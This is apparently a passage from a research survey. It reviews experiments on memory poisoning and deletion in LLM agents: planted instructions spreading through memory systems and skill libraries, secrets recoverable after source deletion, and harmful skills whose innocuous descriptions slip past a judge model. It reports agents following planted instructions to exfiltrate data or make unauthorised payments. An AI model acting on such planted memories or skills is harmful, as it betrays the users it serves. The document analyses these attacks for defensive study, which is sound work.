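| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Once planted text was in the context, agents acted on it in 14% of sessions with Mem0 and 23–24% with each of the other four systems. Differences in later behaviour among those four therefore come almost entirely from how often retrieval returned the text.

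The share of runs affected can differ from the share of later tasks affected. With Letta, the two were close, at only 16.7% of runs and 15.3% of all later tasks, so the instruction seems to have affected either most of a run or none of it. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading, because longer runs contribute more tasks. With A-MEM, the instruction affected far more runs, but usually only some of the tasks in each.

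### Why the systems differ

Mem0 filters content mainly when it writes to memory. It stored the instruction in only 60.75% of runs, probably because its extraction step looks for facts and sometimes drops everything else. When the instruction was stored, Mem0 returned it in roughly 93% of later sessions (56.7 divided by 60.75, assuming that runs with and without a stored instruction were about equally long).

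This filter depends on the model that writes the memories. In a second round of tests with stronger instructions, Mem0 stored 71% of the instructions when using GPT-5.4 mini and 94% when using GLM-5.3 Flash. *MemPoison*, an attack paper from May 2026, reports a larger difference between models for the Hermes agent, where the agent's own model decides what to save. GPT-5.4 saved the planted entry in 83% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 20%. When a separate memory system wrote the memories, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted entry 88% of the time.

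Graphiti nearly always kept the instruction but returned it in only a third of later sessions. Its episodes contain the full text, but the search in this test returned only facts. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the episode contained the instruction word for word, but none of the returned facts mentioned it. An instruction may also be hard to express as a fact about two entities. A claim such as Alice's promotion fits that form much more easily, which could explain why Zep stored rumours so readily.

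This protection comes partly from the configuration. The search that Rasmussen and colleagues describe also returns summaries of entities and of groups of entities, so an application that uses those summaries might show the agent planted text more often. The exact instruction also remains in the episode, where any later feature that reads old episodes could retrieve it.

A-MEM's 89.8% is partly explained by how few notes were in memory in most cases. A-MEM writes one note per session, and a search returns up to five. Judging by the run lengths, about 58% of the later sessions started with five notes or fewer, so a search could return all of them. The notes also keep much of the original session text.

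Memora can return planted text that its search did not find directly. In one run, the search returned 12 facts, and Memora added seven episodes linked to them. It included the episode containing the instruction because a harmless fact was linked to it. Deleting every fact that mentions the instruction would leave that link in place.

The comparison covers complete set-ups with different retrieval limits, from five notes to 20 facts, so it does not isolate the effect of linking notes or extracting facts. Some of the ranking still held across all four models in the second round of tests. The instruction affected the smallest share of later tasks with Graphiti, and A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the more affected systems.

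### How often descendants came back

With A-MEM, the agent received at least one descendant in 8.01 + 31.71 = 39.7% of the sessions that retrieved planted text. That is about 36% of all later sessions, compared with 6% for Graphiti, which retrieved any planted text less often.

The stronger instructions in the second round, which the researchers had optimised for each memory system, raised the descendant share everywhere.

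| System | Descendant share, first round | Descendant share, optimised | Acted on when retrieved, first round | Acted on when retrieved, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 39.7% | 62.8% | 23.4% | 47.1% |
| Graphiti | 18.2% | 37.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| Letta | 22.7% | 53.5% | 23.6% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.9% | 46.1% | 13.9% | 29.3% |
| Memora | 37.7% | 52.3% | 23.7% | 32.1% |

Agents also acted on the text more often when they retrieved it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction looks like an established requirement when several memories repeat it. Obedience could equally increase the number of memories, because agents that obey more often leave more session records from which the system can write descendants. Both effects could operate together, and these figures do not separate them.

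Overall, the optimised instructions did not make agents more likely to obey in the first session. The share of runs in which the agent obeyed immediately fell from 21% to 10% with Mem0 and from 23% to 4% with Graphiti. Both systems nevertheless had more affected tasks later, so a user who watched only the session with the planted text would have underestimated the problem.

The descendant share does not measure residual influence, because the researchers deleted nothing. If they had removed A-MEM's source group just before each retrieval in the first round, the 60.3% of sessions in the source-only group would have lost all the planted text they received. Residual influence after a source-only deletion could be higher or lower than the remaining 39.7%.

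Deleting the source early would probably leave fewer descendants, because it could no longer produce new ones. But removing source entries also frees places in the search results, and descendants that previously ranked too low could fill them. A-MEM may have returned some descendants only because they were linked to a source note, so deleting that note might stop them from being retrieved. Agents can also retrieve planted content without acting on it, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often agents acted in each of the three groups. A high rate in the descendants-only group would suggest that descendants can sustain the behaviour without the source.

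MemoryDojo keeps retrieved entries out of new writes, so it probably understates how much planted content spreads in products such as Amazon's Bedrock, where the model reads earlier summaries when it writes the next one. A-MEM and Memora can still spread content in this test because they read old entries during the update.

All the attributions also depend on a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which judged whether each entry contained planted content. An entry with only part of the instruction counted the same as an exact copy. A truthful record of a task that the agent did under the instruction's influence is hard to classify, and the model might label it as planted content or as an ordinary task. The paper reports no comparison with human judgements, so a gap of a few points between two systems' descendant shares means little.

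### Longer runs and a fuller memory

In the mixed-domain runs, agents using A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 or Memora acted on the instruction less often when more than 30 sessions had passed since its insertion than in the first ten sessions. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15% throughout, and more than half of the sessions still retrieved planted text.

Letta's core blocks are a likely reason, because text in a core block does not have to outrank other memories in a search. In one single-domain run, Letta wrote the instruction into a core block after the first session, and 19 sessions later that block was still the first item in the agent's retrieved memory.

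The instruction mostly affected tasks in its target domain. With Memora, agents acted on it in 24% of tasks in that domain and 3% of tasks in the others. Retrieval explains little of the gap, since Memora returned planted text in 84% of the related sessions and 71% of the unrelated ones. In most of the unrelated sessions, the agent received the instruction but did not follow it. Graphiti was the only system with no affected tasks outside the target domain.

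The results changed sharply when the memory already contained ordinary conversations. The next table compares results on the same mixed-domain tasks with and without about 48 earlier sessions in memory.

| System | Retrieved, empty memory | Retrieved, earlier history | Tasks acted on, empty memory | Tasks acted on, earlier history | Runs affected, empty memory | Runs affected, earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
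| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Letta went from the highest share of affected tasks to none. It still stored the instruction in 96% of runs, and about 200 later sessions retrieved some of it, but the agent never acted on it. With only 124 runs per system, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% of runs.

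Yang and colleagues think the existing memories influenced what Letta moved into its core blocks and how it summarised new material. Another of their tests is consistent with this. When they planted the optimised instructions halfway through single-domain runs instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected dropped from 46% to 7% with Letta but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21% to 25%. An instruction seems much more likely to gain a permanent place in Letta's memory if it arrives while that memory is nearly empty.

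The order in which an agent processes the same experiences can change what it does later. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical records and an identical update procedure, varied only the order, and found this effect with some procedures. They used their own memory design rather than Letta, so the result supports the explanation only in general terms.

For the other systems, a fuller memory weakened the attack but did not stop it. Memora returned planted text less often, but 45% of runs still had at least one affected task. Agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 also answered questions about the user's earlier conversations less accurately when the run included a planted instruction.

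### Survival through 40 rounds of harmless dialogue

The May paper *MemPoison* tested more directly whether a memory system's own maintenance removes a planted entry. A July 2026 benchmark with 1,227 test cases has the same name but is a separate work. In the May paper's main experiments, each agent started with 2,000 harmless entries, and the researchers usually added a single planted one through conversation. The table gives results for the 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, by type of maintenance. Attack success is how often the planted entry determined the agent's answer.

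| Maintenance | Attack success after 10 rounds | Attack success after 40 rounds | Ordinary accuracy after 10 rounds | Ordinary accuracy after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Updating | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Forgetting | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Consolidation lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points and attack success by only 4. Repeated rewriting would therefore destroy much useful memory before it removed the planted entry. Forgetting lowered attack success the most, but it lowered accuracy even more.

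These success rates are much higher than MemoryDojo's because the question that activates the attack in *MemPoison* always contains a phrase tied to the planted entry, which makes the entry easy to retrieve. MemoryDojo's later tasks are ordinary requests, so the agent has to retrieve the instruction without such a phrase. An entry can therefore be intact and still rarely affect everyday work. The *MemPoison* attackers also designed their entry to survive rewriting, so a carelessly worded one might fare worse.

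The lifecycle test does not show which entries were still influencing the agent after 40 rounds. The original may have survived every round, or consolidation may have moved its content into new summaries. The researchers did not delete the original or trace the entries derived from it, so either could explain the 0.92.

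## What an agent can still reveal after the source record is deleted

Deleting the original entry and then testing the agent again would distinguish between those two explanations. Saleh and colleagues ran this kind of test in *AfterDeleteBench* (October 2026), using secrets instead of attacks. A user tells an agent a code, a summary that includes the code enters the agent's memory, and a program deletes the user's message. The researchers then ask the agent for the code.

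### One agent with the secret and one without

For each test case, the researchers build two versions of the same memory, one in which a user message contains the code and one in which a neutral message replaces it. Both versions go through the same consolidation and deletion, and a program checks that the deleted message is gone. The model then receives whatever is left in memory and a question such as "What is my access code?"

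A recovery counts only if the submitted answer matches the code exactly. The recovery gap is the difference between the two versions:

$$\Delta\text{Rec} = \text{Rec}_{\text{exposed, then deleted}} - \text{Rec}_{\text{never exposed}}$$

Each term is the share of test cases in which the agent gave the right code. Subtracting the second term removes lucky guesses and anything the model could work out from the background records.

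The benchmark has two memory designs. Flat memory contains only individual records. Hierarchical memory also contains a summary, which a program makes by sorting the records and joining their full text. Deleting a message doesn't change this summary, so the test removes only the source and leaves exactly one known item derived from it.

### Two thirds of the codes came back

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and a single direct question. With hierarchical memory, the agent recovered 136 of 200 codes, and 128 of 200 in a second set with new templates and vocabulary. Agents that had never seen the code recovered none in either set, so the gaps were 0.680 and 0.640. With flat memory, the gap was zero, which suggests that the code survived through the summary.

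The average conceals a sharp split between kinds of test case.

| How the records contained the code | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| One record stated it | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Several records restated it | 38 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Other records gave related clues | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Separate records held its parts | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Without the last row, the agent recovered 91% and 85% of the codes.

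More elaborate questioning recovered little more. A fixed script of up to ten questions raised the gaps to 0.735 and 0.745, and two questioning strategies trained by reinforcement learning did no better than the script. Across all strategies and repetitions, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question, so someone who simply asks would find most of what this kind of summary reveals. The leak also persisted, with gaps between 0.535 and 0.665, when the researchers stored the memory in another format or showed the model only the half of the entries most relevant to the question.

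### Putting a code back together

The experiment with a region, a word and a number showed that models can reassemble a code from its parts when the parts have labels and the memory includes the rule for joining them. The zeros in the last row therefore don't mean that models lack this ability. Each cell below gives the gap for familiar templates, then for new ones.

| Model | Complete code in memory | Only the separate parts | Number missing |
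|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.538 / 0.587 | 0.817 / 0.615 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 / 0.721 | 0.990 / 0.856 | 0 / 0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.962 / 0.971 | 0.923 / 0.923 | 0 / 0 |

Qwen was better at giving parts of the code than the complete code. It failed to give the complete code in more than 40% of cases, even though the code was in its prompt. The recovery rate therefore depends on how well a model answers as well as on what its memory contains, so a low rate is weak evidence that a deletion worked.

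Even where the results on the right are zero, the replies still gave away everything in the code except the number. Both the region and the word appeared in at least 93 of 104 cases in every test except Qwen's with new templates, where each appeared in 69. If the missing number had three digits, anyone who read such a reply could find it in at most 1,000 guesses. Only lineage deletion, which also removed the parts, reduced both complete and partial disclosure to zero.

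### When the agent saves what it recovered

Agents often save things that come up in conversation. If an agent reveals a deleted secret and then stores its own answer, the secret is back in memory. Saleh and colleagues call this write-back. To measure its effect, they made two copies of each memory from which an agent had just recovered a code, then saved the code in one copy and left the other unchanged. They then asked for the code again in a new session that had no access to the earlier conversation.

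| Model | Templates | Recalled, code not saved | Recalled, code saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | familiar | 64 of 76 | 76 of 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | new | 58 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Mistral-7B | familiar | 72 of 74 | 72 of 74 |
| Mistral-7B | new | 52 of 56 | 56 of 56 |
| Phi-3-medium | familiar | 78 of 78 | 77 of 78 |
| Phi-3-medium | new | 68 of 74 | 64 of 74 |

Write-back clearly helped Qwen. The other two models recalled nearly every code without it, so they had little room to improve. Phi-3's drop with new templates seems to be mostly a scoring effect, because in nine of the ten cases where its score changed, saving the code made no difference to whether the reply contained it.

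The saved answer may be a more serious consequence than higher recall, because it is a new record written after the deletion. If somebody later found and removed the summary, the code would still be in the new record. Lineage deletion would reach that record only if the system had logged that the answer drew on the summary. The researchers did not test such a second clean-up.

In testing, a filter that recognises the deleted code blocked every attempt to store it again. But the summary was still there, and agents recalled the code in a new session in 68% of cases with familiar templates and 64% with new ones. The filter also compares exact characters, so the same code with different capitalisation would get past it.

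### Disclosures that the scorer missed

A scoring error at first made Mistral and Phi-3 appear not to leak at all. The prompt told models to put their answer inside a nested field, but the scoring program looked for it one level higher. Qwen usually put its answer where the program looked, despite the instructions. Mistral and Phi-3 followed the instructions more closely, so the program missed their answers and gave them zero.

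When the researchers repeated the test and kept the full replies, the scoring program still gave both models 0 out of 104 with familiar templates, even though Mistral's replies contained the code in 77 cases and Phi-3's in 78. Once the prompt and the program agreed on the format, the gaps were 0.721 for Mistral and 0.750 for Phi-3. The replies from the earliest runs no longer exist, so nobody can tell how much the models disclosed in them.

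The mismatch could even make saving the code appear to protect it. All 76 of Qwen's later replies contained the code whether or not the agent had saved it, but with the old answer format, measured recall fell from 72 cases to 55 when the agent had saved it. A zero score on a deletion test therefore needs to be confirmed by searching the full replies.

### What the codes leave open

The summary in these tests is a verbatim copy of the records, so nothing is lost in consolidation, and the two-thirds figure cannot show how often a summary written by a model would preserve a secret. The zero result after lineage deletion also follows almost directly from the design, since the program recorded every source of every summary. No group kept the original message, so the gap does not measure residual influence.

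The secrets were synthetic codes, which counted as revealed only if the agent reproduced them exactly. Exact matching makes scoring simple, but it would miss nearly all of the many wordings in which a planted preference can survive.

In MemoryDojo, agents often retrieved planted text without acting on it, so an agent that can name the planted supplier when asked may still order from someone else. Conversely, the record of the toner order could influence the next purchase even if the agent can no longer report what the web page claimed. A recovery rate can therefore overstate or understate the influence that remains.

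### Summaries written by a model

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Workday, addresses two of these gaps by using a language model to write the summaries and including a condition with no deletion. The researchers hid synthetic codes in chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark of multi-session conversations. The agent's memory held either the raw messages, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary of each session.

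Summarising alone removed many of the codes. Across 500 chat histories, questioning the agent extracted 73% of the codes from raw memory and 29% from key facts when it ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B. With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 70% and 28%. With one-sentence summaries, the rate fell only slightly further for Gemma, to 27%, but dropped to 2% for GPT-4o-mini.

The deletion test used 50 chat histories. The researchers asked for each code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and tried a jailbreak (a prompt meant to override the model's safety training). The table gives the share of codes the agent revealed. GPT-4o-mini has no column for one-sentence summaries because the study lacks comparison figures for that setting.

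| What the deletion changed | Gemma, raw messages | Gemma, key facts | Gemma, one sentence | GPT-4o-mini, raw messages | GPT-4o-mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 19% | 70% | 20% |
| Raw messages only | 0% | 21% | 19% | 0% | 22% |
| Raw messages and summaries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row covers three methods that all gave the same result: rewriting the summary from cleaned messages, removing the code from every entry and dropping any entry this left empty, and replacing the code with a redaction marker. With only 50 histories, a true rate of a few percent could still have produced these zeros.

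Unlike *AfterDeleteBench*, this study has a condition in which everything stayed in memory, so we can calculate the share of recoverability left after source-only deletion. Lucky guesses can be ignored, because there were about 5.6 billion possible codes and an agent that never saw a code would essentially never guess it. For Gemma with key facts, the share is 21/21, or 100%.

That ratio apparently comes from an agent that read only the summaries, so deleting the raw messages could not have changed its answers. If it had also been able to read the raw messages, its recovery rate without deletion should have been close to 79%, but it was 21%. An agent that can search both, as in MemGPT, would lose more. If the same rates applied, deleting the raw messages would reduce its recovery rate from about 79% to 21%, roughly a quarter of what it was.

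The 21% may also understate what happens to planted preferences. Chen and colleagues separately tested how well agents recalled ordinary facts about the user. With Gemma, recall of facts that can be paraphrased was nearly the same from raw messages (44%) and summaries (43%). Recall of facts that depend on an exact string fell from 40% with raw messages to 37% with key facts and 32% with one-sentence summaries. A preference can be paraphrased, so a summary is more likely to preserve it than to preserve a random code.

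### Secrets that other records give away

Sometimes deleting a record and everything derived from it is not enough, because unrelated records point to the same conclusion. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed 456 secrets that can be inferred this way and spread the evidence through long conversations. In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. No other message states this, but one names the firm, another names its owner, and others reveal the owner's spouse and the spouse's job.

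The researchers tested five memory designs with four models each, deleting the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. They then asked a multiple-choice question about each secret. When the assistant used its own memory search, it answered 17–77% of the questions correctly, depending on the design and model. When the researchers gave the same model all the surviving evidence, it answered 85–99% correctly, compared with 94–100% before the deletion.

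The second figure is high partly because the researchers made sure that the evidence was sufficient without the original statement. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because it shows that an assistant can fail to answer a question even when its memory still supports the answer. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a model, widened the gap in relative terms. In the design that stores and retrieves single messages, the assistant then answered only 8–11% of the questions through its own search, but 41–46% when it was given the remaining evidence. A better search engine or a differently worded question could still reveal those secrets.

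Planted content usually starts without a trail of supporting records in the agent's memory, because the claim is false. Truthful records of later orders from the planted supplier could create one.

### Requests that never reach the memory

All these experiments delete records directly, but most users would ask the assistant to forget something. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested 135 such requests on six memory systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and LangMem. Each dialogue had a control version without the request, so that a system that had never stored the information would not be counted as having forgotten it.

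No system fully satisfied more than 2 of the 135 requests to forget a fact (1.5%). To satisfy a request, the agent had to withhold the fact even when asked through a role play or a jailbreak, remember unrelated facts, and still be able to learn a similar new one. On plain questions alone, the memory systems passed between 7% and 41% of the time.

The main cause was that the request deleted nothing in most of the systems, not that a summary survived. The simplest system stored "please forget this" as one more message, even though the assistant in the dialogue had confirmed the request. LangMem did delete entries, but with one model it also removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address. A-MEM did somewhat better than most because a new request can make the model rewrite related notes, the same step through which planted content can spread. Xie and colleagues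 therefore measured a more basic failure than the survival of derived memories, since a user who relies on such a request may not have deleted even the source record.

### Why deletion worked in the July *MemPoison* benchmark

In the July 2026 benchmark *MemPoison*, deleting the planted content from the memory store and then repeating the search and the question corrected more than 90% of the answers the content had changed. This seems to contradict the results on summaries.

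The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. At the first, a single record contains the harmful content. At the second, several harmless-looking records become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together. At the third, a record has no effect until a later request meets a certain condition. The researchers tried deleting the content from the store, and also tried removing it only from the three entries the agent had retrieved.

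| Level | Answers corrected after deletion from the store | Answers corrected after removal from the retrieved entries |
|---|---|---|
| Single record | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Several records together | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Dormant record | 93.1% | 92.2% |

The study also reports how often agents gave the harmful answer before and after the planted records were removed from the retrieved entries. The rate fell from 37.4% to 1.1% for single records, from 86.2% to 1.8% for combined records and from 53.9% to 3.0% for dormant ones, so 2–6% of the original rate remained. This figure resembles a measure of residual influence, but it doesn't subtract the rate in a clean group, and it covers only cases in which the agent had stored and retrieved the planted content.

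Whether these results conflict with the others depends on whether the memories contained derived entries. The researchers used three storage formats. The first keeps each message as a block of text, so it had no derived entries to leave behind. The second splits messages into short facts. The third, called hierarchical notes, stores the message and two kinds of derived entry: a note written from the message, and a summary of the whole episode that also draws on harmless records.

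The deletion, however, covered more than the original message. When one planted message produced several records, the researchers treated them all as planted content and removed them together. This is closer to lineage deletion than to source-only deletion, and the high recovery rates are consistent with the zeros that Saleh and colleagues and the Workday study found after cleaning the summaries too. The paper does not specify whether the deleted records included the episode summary. If that summary stayed, it rarely caused harm, perhaps because the search returned only three results and other records could fill those places.

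The agents in *MemPoison* also had harmless records containing the right answer, and their accuracy was very low when they had no memory. Once a false address is removed, an agent can use the true one, but a deleted secret has no correct replacement.

Before the test question, the agents had no further sessions in which they could have acted on the planted content and written new memories about it. The recovery rates therefore apply to an early and fairly complete clean-up. They are also averages over the storage formats, so they do not show whether recovery was worse with hierarchical notes, the only format with a summary that could have kept the planted content in memory.

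## Skills that outlive the experience they were learned from

In most of the deletion tests so far, the derived notes and summaries were stored in the same memory as their source messages. An agent that learns from its work usually writes new skills to a separate library, so clearing the task records doesn't remove them. A skill also directs behaviour more closely than a stored fact does, because it lists the steps to take, while a note about Alice's promotion is one input to a decision.

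### From task record to skill

The skill library goes back to *Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. When GPT-4 wrote code for a new ability, such as mining a diamond, and verified that it worked, the system added the code to a searchable library. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes such libraries from two simpler ways of reusing experience, storing the raw record of a task and noting a general strategy. Unlike a record or a strategy, a skill is something the agent can run directly and combine with other skills.

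Today a skill is usually a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), an agent loads only the short descriptions of its skills when it starts, and reads a skill's full instructions when it needs them. People still write most skills by hand, but *EvoSkill* and a growing number of other systems write them automatically.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the automatic process into four steps. The system loads past experience, a model turns it into skills, the system stores them in the library, and a router picks the ones that suit a new task. They tested two systems that work this way. The first, *SkillX* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), builds its library from records of completed tasks. The second, *Anything2Skill* (2026), can also start from documents. Its model first identifies separate candidate skills in the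 text, then expands each into a structured draft. The system also links every skill to its source text, which would help with a later clean-up.

In the invented office example, the model might turn the record of the toner order into a skill for buying office supplies, with opening the planted supplier's website as the first step. The agent could then buy from that supplier without the record, the reflection or the original web page.

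### Seventeen, ten and eight tasks

Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab planted 65 task records, each containing an unwanted action such as sending the user's data to an outsider or making an unauthorised payment. They could not edit the skill library or the program that writes it. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, wrote the skills, chose among them and judged the results.

For the deletion test, they ran the same 25 tasks on SkillX under three conditions.

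| What the agent had | Unwanted behaviour triggered | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The planted record, in its context | 68% | 17 of 25 |
| The skills derived from the records | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| The same skills, after deletion of the records | 32% | 8 of 25 |

They divide 32 by 40 and report that 80% of the attacks through skills persist after deletion. The comparison is based on 8 tasks against 10.

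The drop in the rate is odd because deletion did not change the skill library, and the router chose from that library in both skill conditions. If the records played no other part, the behaviour should still have appeared in ten tasks. The most likely explanation is ordinary variation, because the router and the judge are both language models and can answer differently each time. If every task had an independent 40% chance of triggering the behaviour, two identical runs of 25 tasks would differ by two or three tasks on average. The 80% would then reflect how repeatable the test is, and deletion would have removed nothing from the skill route. Alternatively, the records may still have influenced the agent in the second condition through a path the description leaves out. Running that condition twice would help distinguish these explanations.

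The 80% is also not a measure of residual influence, because the test had neither a clean group nor a group that kept everything. An agent with both the records and the skills might trigger the behaviour in about 68% of tasks, the same rate as with the records alone. Deleting the records would then leave 32/68, or 47%, of the original rate.

### What counted as a trigger

In the deletion test, Ying and colleagues counted a task as triggered if the router chose a skill that a proxy flagged as harmful. The proxy combined a list of risky text patterns with a judgement by the same DeepSeek model. The rates therefore measure how often the router picked a suspicious skill, and no agent in the test sent any data or money. In a small additional check, the model wrote code for four tasks with planted skills and two without. The code contained a risky call in three of the tasks with planted skills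 and in none of the others.

The proxy may also miss harmful skills, since the judge recognised only a small share of the skills made from planted records. The true rates could therefore be higher than reported. They could also be lower, because an agent can read a harmful skill and decline to follow it.

Two larger tests have a different weakness because their skill libraries came mostly or entirely from planted records. On SkillX, where 305 of the 356 skills came from such records, the router picked a suspicious skill for 18 of 32 tasks aimed at the planted behaviour and for 3 of 15 unrelated tasks. On Anything2Skill, a suspicious skill was picked for 58 of 65 tasks, but all 30 skills in the library came from planted records, so a search could hardly return anything else. A real library would contain mostly ordinary skills, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a few planted ones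 would be picked.

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the SkillJack attack nine times on each of two other skill-writing systems, which proved harder to poison. The complete planted behaviour made it into a skill in three of the nine attempts on Trace2Skill and none on AutoSkill. The persistence figure applies only after a system has accepted the record and written a working skill from it.

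### The judge flags the record but not the skill

Inspecting a skill library can miss harmful skills, even when the planted records they came from are easy to detect. Ying and colleagues had their judge classify the records and the skills. It flagged 98.5% of the planted records (64 of 65) but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them (30 of 264). With Anything2Skill, which produced skills from only 27 of the 65 records, the rate fell from 100% for records to 44% for skills.

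Part of the drop on SkillX probably comes from splitting each record into about four skills, some of which would be harmless by themselves. One example in the paper yields a skill that only lists the songs in the user's library and another that sends song details away. If only one skill in four contained the unwanted step, a perfect judge would flag 25% of the skills. The share of records with at least one flagged skill would better measure what a reviewer would miss.

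Splitting is only part of the explanation. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 11 when it saw only their content, and 3 when it also saw their names and documentation. On Anything2Skill, the numbers were 14 and 8 out of 30. The skill writer had given harmful steps innocuous descriptions, and the judge relied on those descriptions. Mem0 similarly removed the source of a claim, but here the text that replaces the source also presents the procedure as safe.

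Removing some harmful skills can lead an agent to use others that remain. On SkillX, reviewing skills before admission reduced the harmful behaviour to 1 of 15 tasks, and a monitor that blocked listed actions reduced it to none. When both were used, the behaviour occurred in two tasks. The review had removed the skills the router would have chosen, so the router chose other harmful ones, which led the agent to take actions that were not on the monitor's list. Fifteen tasks are too few to show that this happens generally, but the result is a reason to retest a library after removing skills from it.

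### Defective skills that nobody planted

A skill can be faulty even if no attacker tampered with it, and the agent may then use it while learning new ones. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), also at Tencent, tracked this over five rounds in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*. Their agent worked through 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks with automatically checked results. After each round, a model wrote new skills from that round's records, and the system added them all to the skill pool.

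Let $M_{r-1}$ be the pool before round $r$ and $S_r$ the skills written in that round. Then

$$S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1}), \qquad M_r = M_{r-1} \cup S_r$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the whole process of solving the tasks and writing skills from the results. In the first expression, the new skills are a random outcome of this process that depends on the existing pool, so a bad skill can affect every later one. The old skills stay in the pool, unlike MemGPT's old summaries, so the agent reads the bad skill together with the later skills it influenced.

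| Round | Skills in the pool | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 46% |
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

The new skills helped at first, but most of the gain was gone by round 5. Success fell most steeply on the hardest tasks, from 53% in round 2 to 35% in round 5.

The peak may be at round 2 or round 3, because the study's figures conflict. Its separate results for 2 easy, 31 medium and 17 hard tasks add up to 62% for round 2 and 60% for round 3, the reverse of the totals in the table. Both sets of figures show a rise followed by a fall.

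The same pool of skills still helped on short tasks. On 200 tasks that each required a single command, the agent solved 57.5% with its three starting skills and 65.5% with all 179. Shang and colleagues suggest that contamination does the most harm in long tasks, where the agent uses many skills in succession.

One reported example of a lineage is a skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a system for tracking changes to files. The model wrote it in round 3, and it led to two more skills in round 4, for merging and for rebasing (two ways of combining lines of work). Removing the first skill left the other two in place, and the agent then failed 4 of 7 Git tasks in a separate test set.

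Failing 4 of the 7 tasks (57%) is weak evidence that the two derived skills caused the failures, because the same model failed 68% of the 25 tasks in that test set with only the three starting skills. Testing whether the derived skills were the cause would require running the same seven tasks without them.

### Is the damage irreversible?

Shang and colleagues next tried to repair the pool from round 5. They first removed eight skills they had identified as harmful sources. In a second version, they also removed the skills derived from those eight, using lineage information that they note existing skill libraries do not record. The table uses their more precise scores, which give a drop of 12.3 points from the peak.

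| Clean-up of the round 5 pool | Tasks solved | Points recovered | Share of the drop still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0 | 100% |
| Eight source skills | 51.7% | 1.7 | 86% |
| The eight and their whole lineage | 56.7% | 6.7 | 46% |

Lineage deletion recovered about four times as much as source-only deletion but still left 5.6 points unrecovered. The researchers conclude from this that contamination is structurally irreversible and that systems have to catch bad skills before admitting them.

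The experiment is too small to support so strong a conclusion. The 95% confidence band around each round's score is about 30 points wide. All the conditions use the same 50 tasks, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise than the bands suggest, but the differences are still small. Going by the rounded scores, the source-only clean-up solved one more task than no clean-up, and the whole drop from the peak is about six tasks. Shang and colleagues accept that tests of single rounds lack statistical power and rely on the shape of the curve instead. But the rounds are not independent, since each pool contains the one before, and one bad batch in round 4 would lower both of the last two scores.

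The paper also gives the source-only recovery as 17%, which matches the rounded scores of 2 points out of 12, but 1.7 out of 12.3 is 14%. The discrepancy is minor, but it shows how much a percentage based on a single task can vary.

The clean-up of the "whole lineage" may have missed some descendants. Shang and colleagues define a skill's descendants as all skills written with it in context. The agent had the entire pool in context, so by this definition every skill from rounds 2 to 5 descends from every skill from round 1. But the paper names only two descendants in the Git example, so the clean-up presumably followed a narrower rule, and some of the 5.6 points may be due to skills it left behind.

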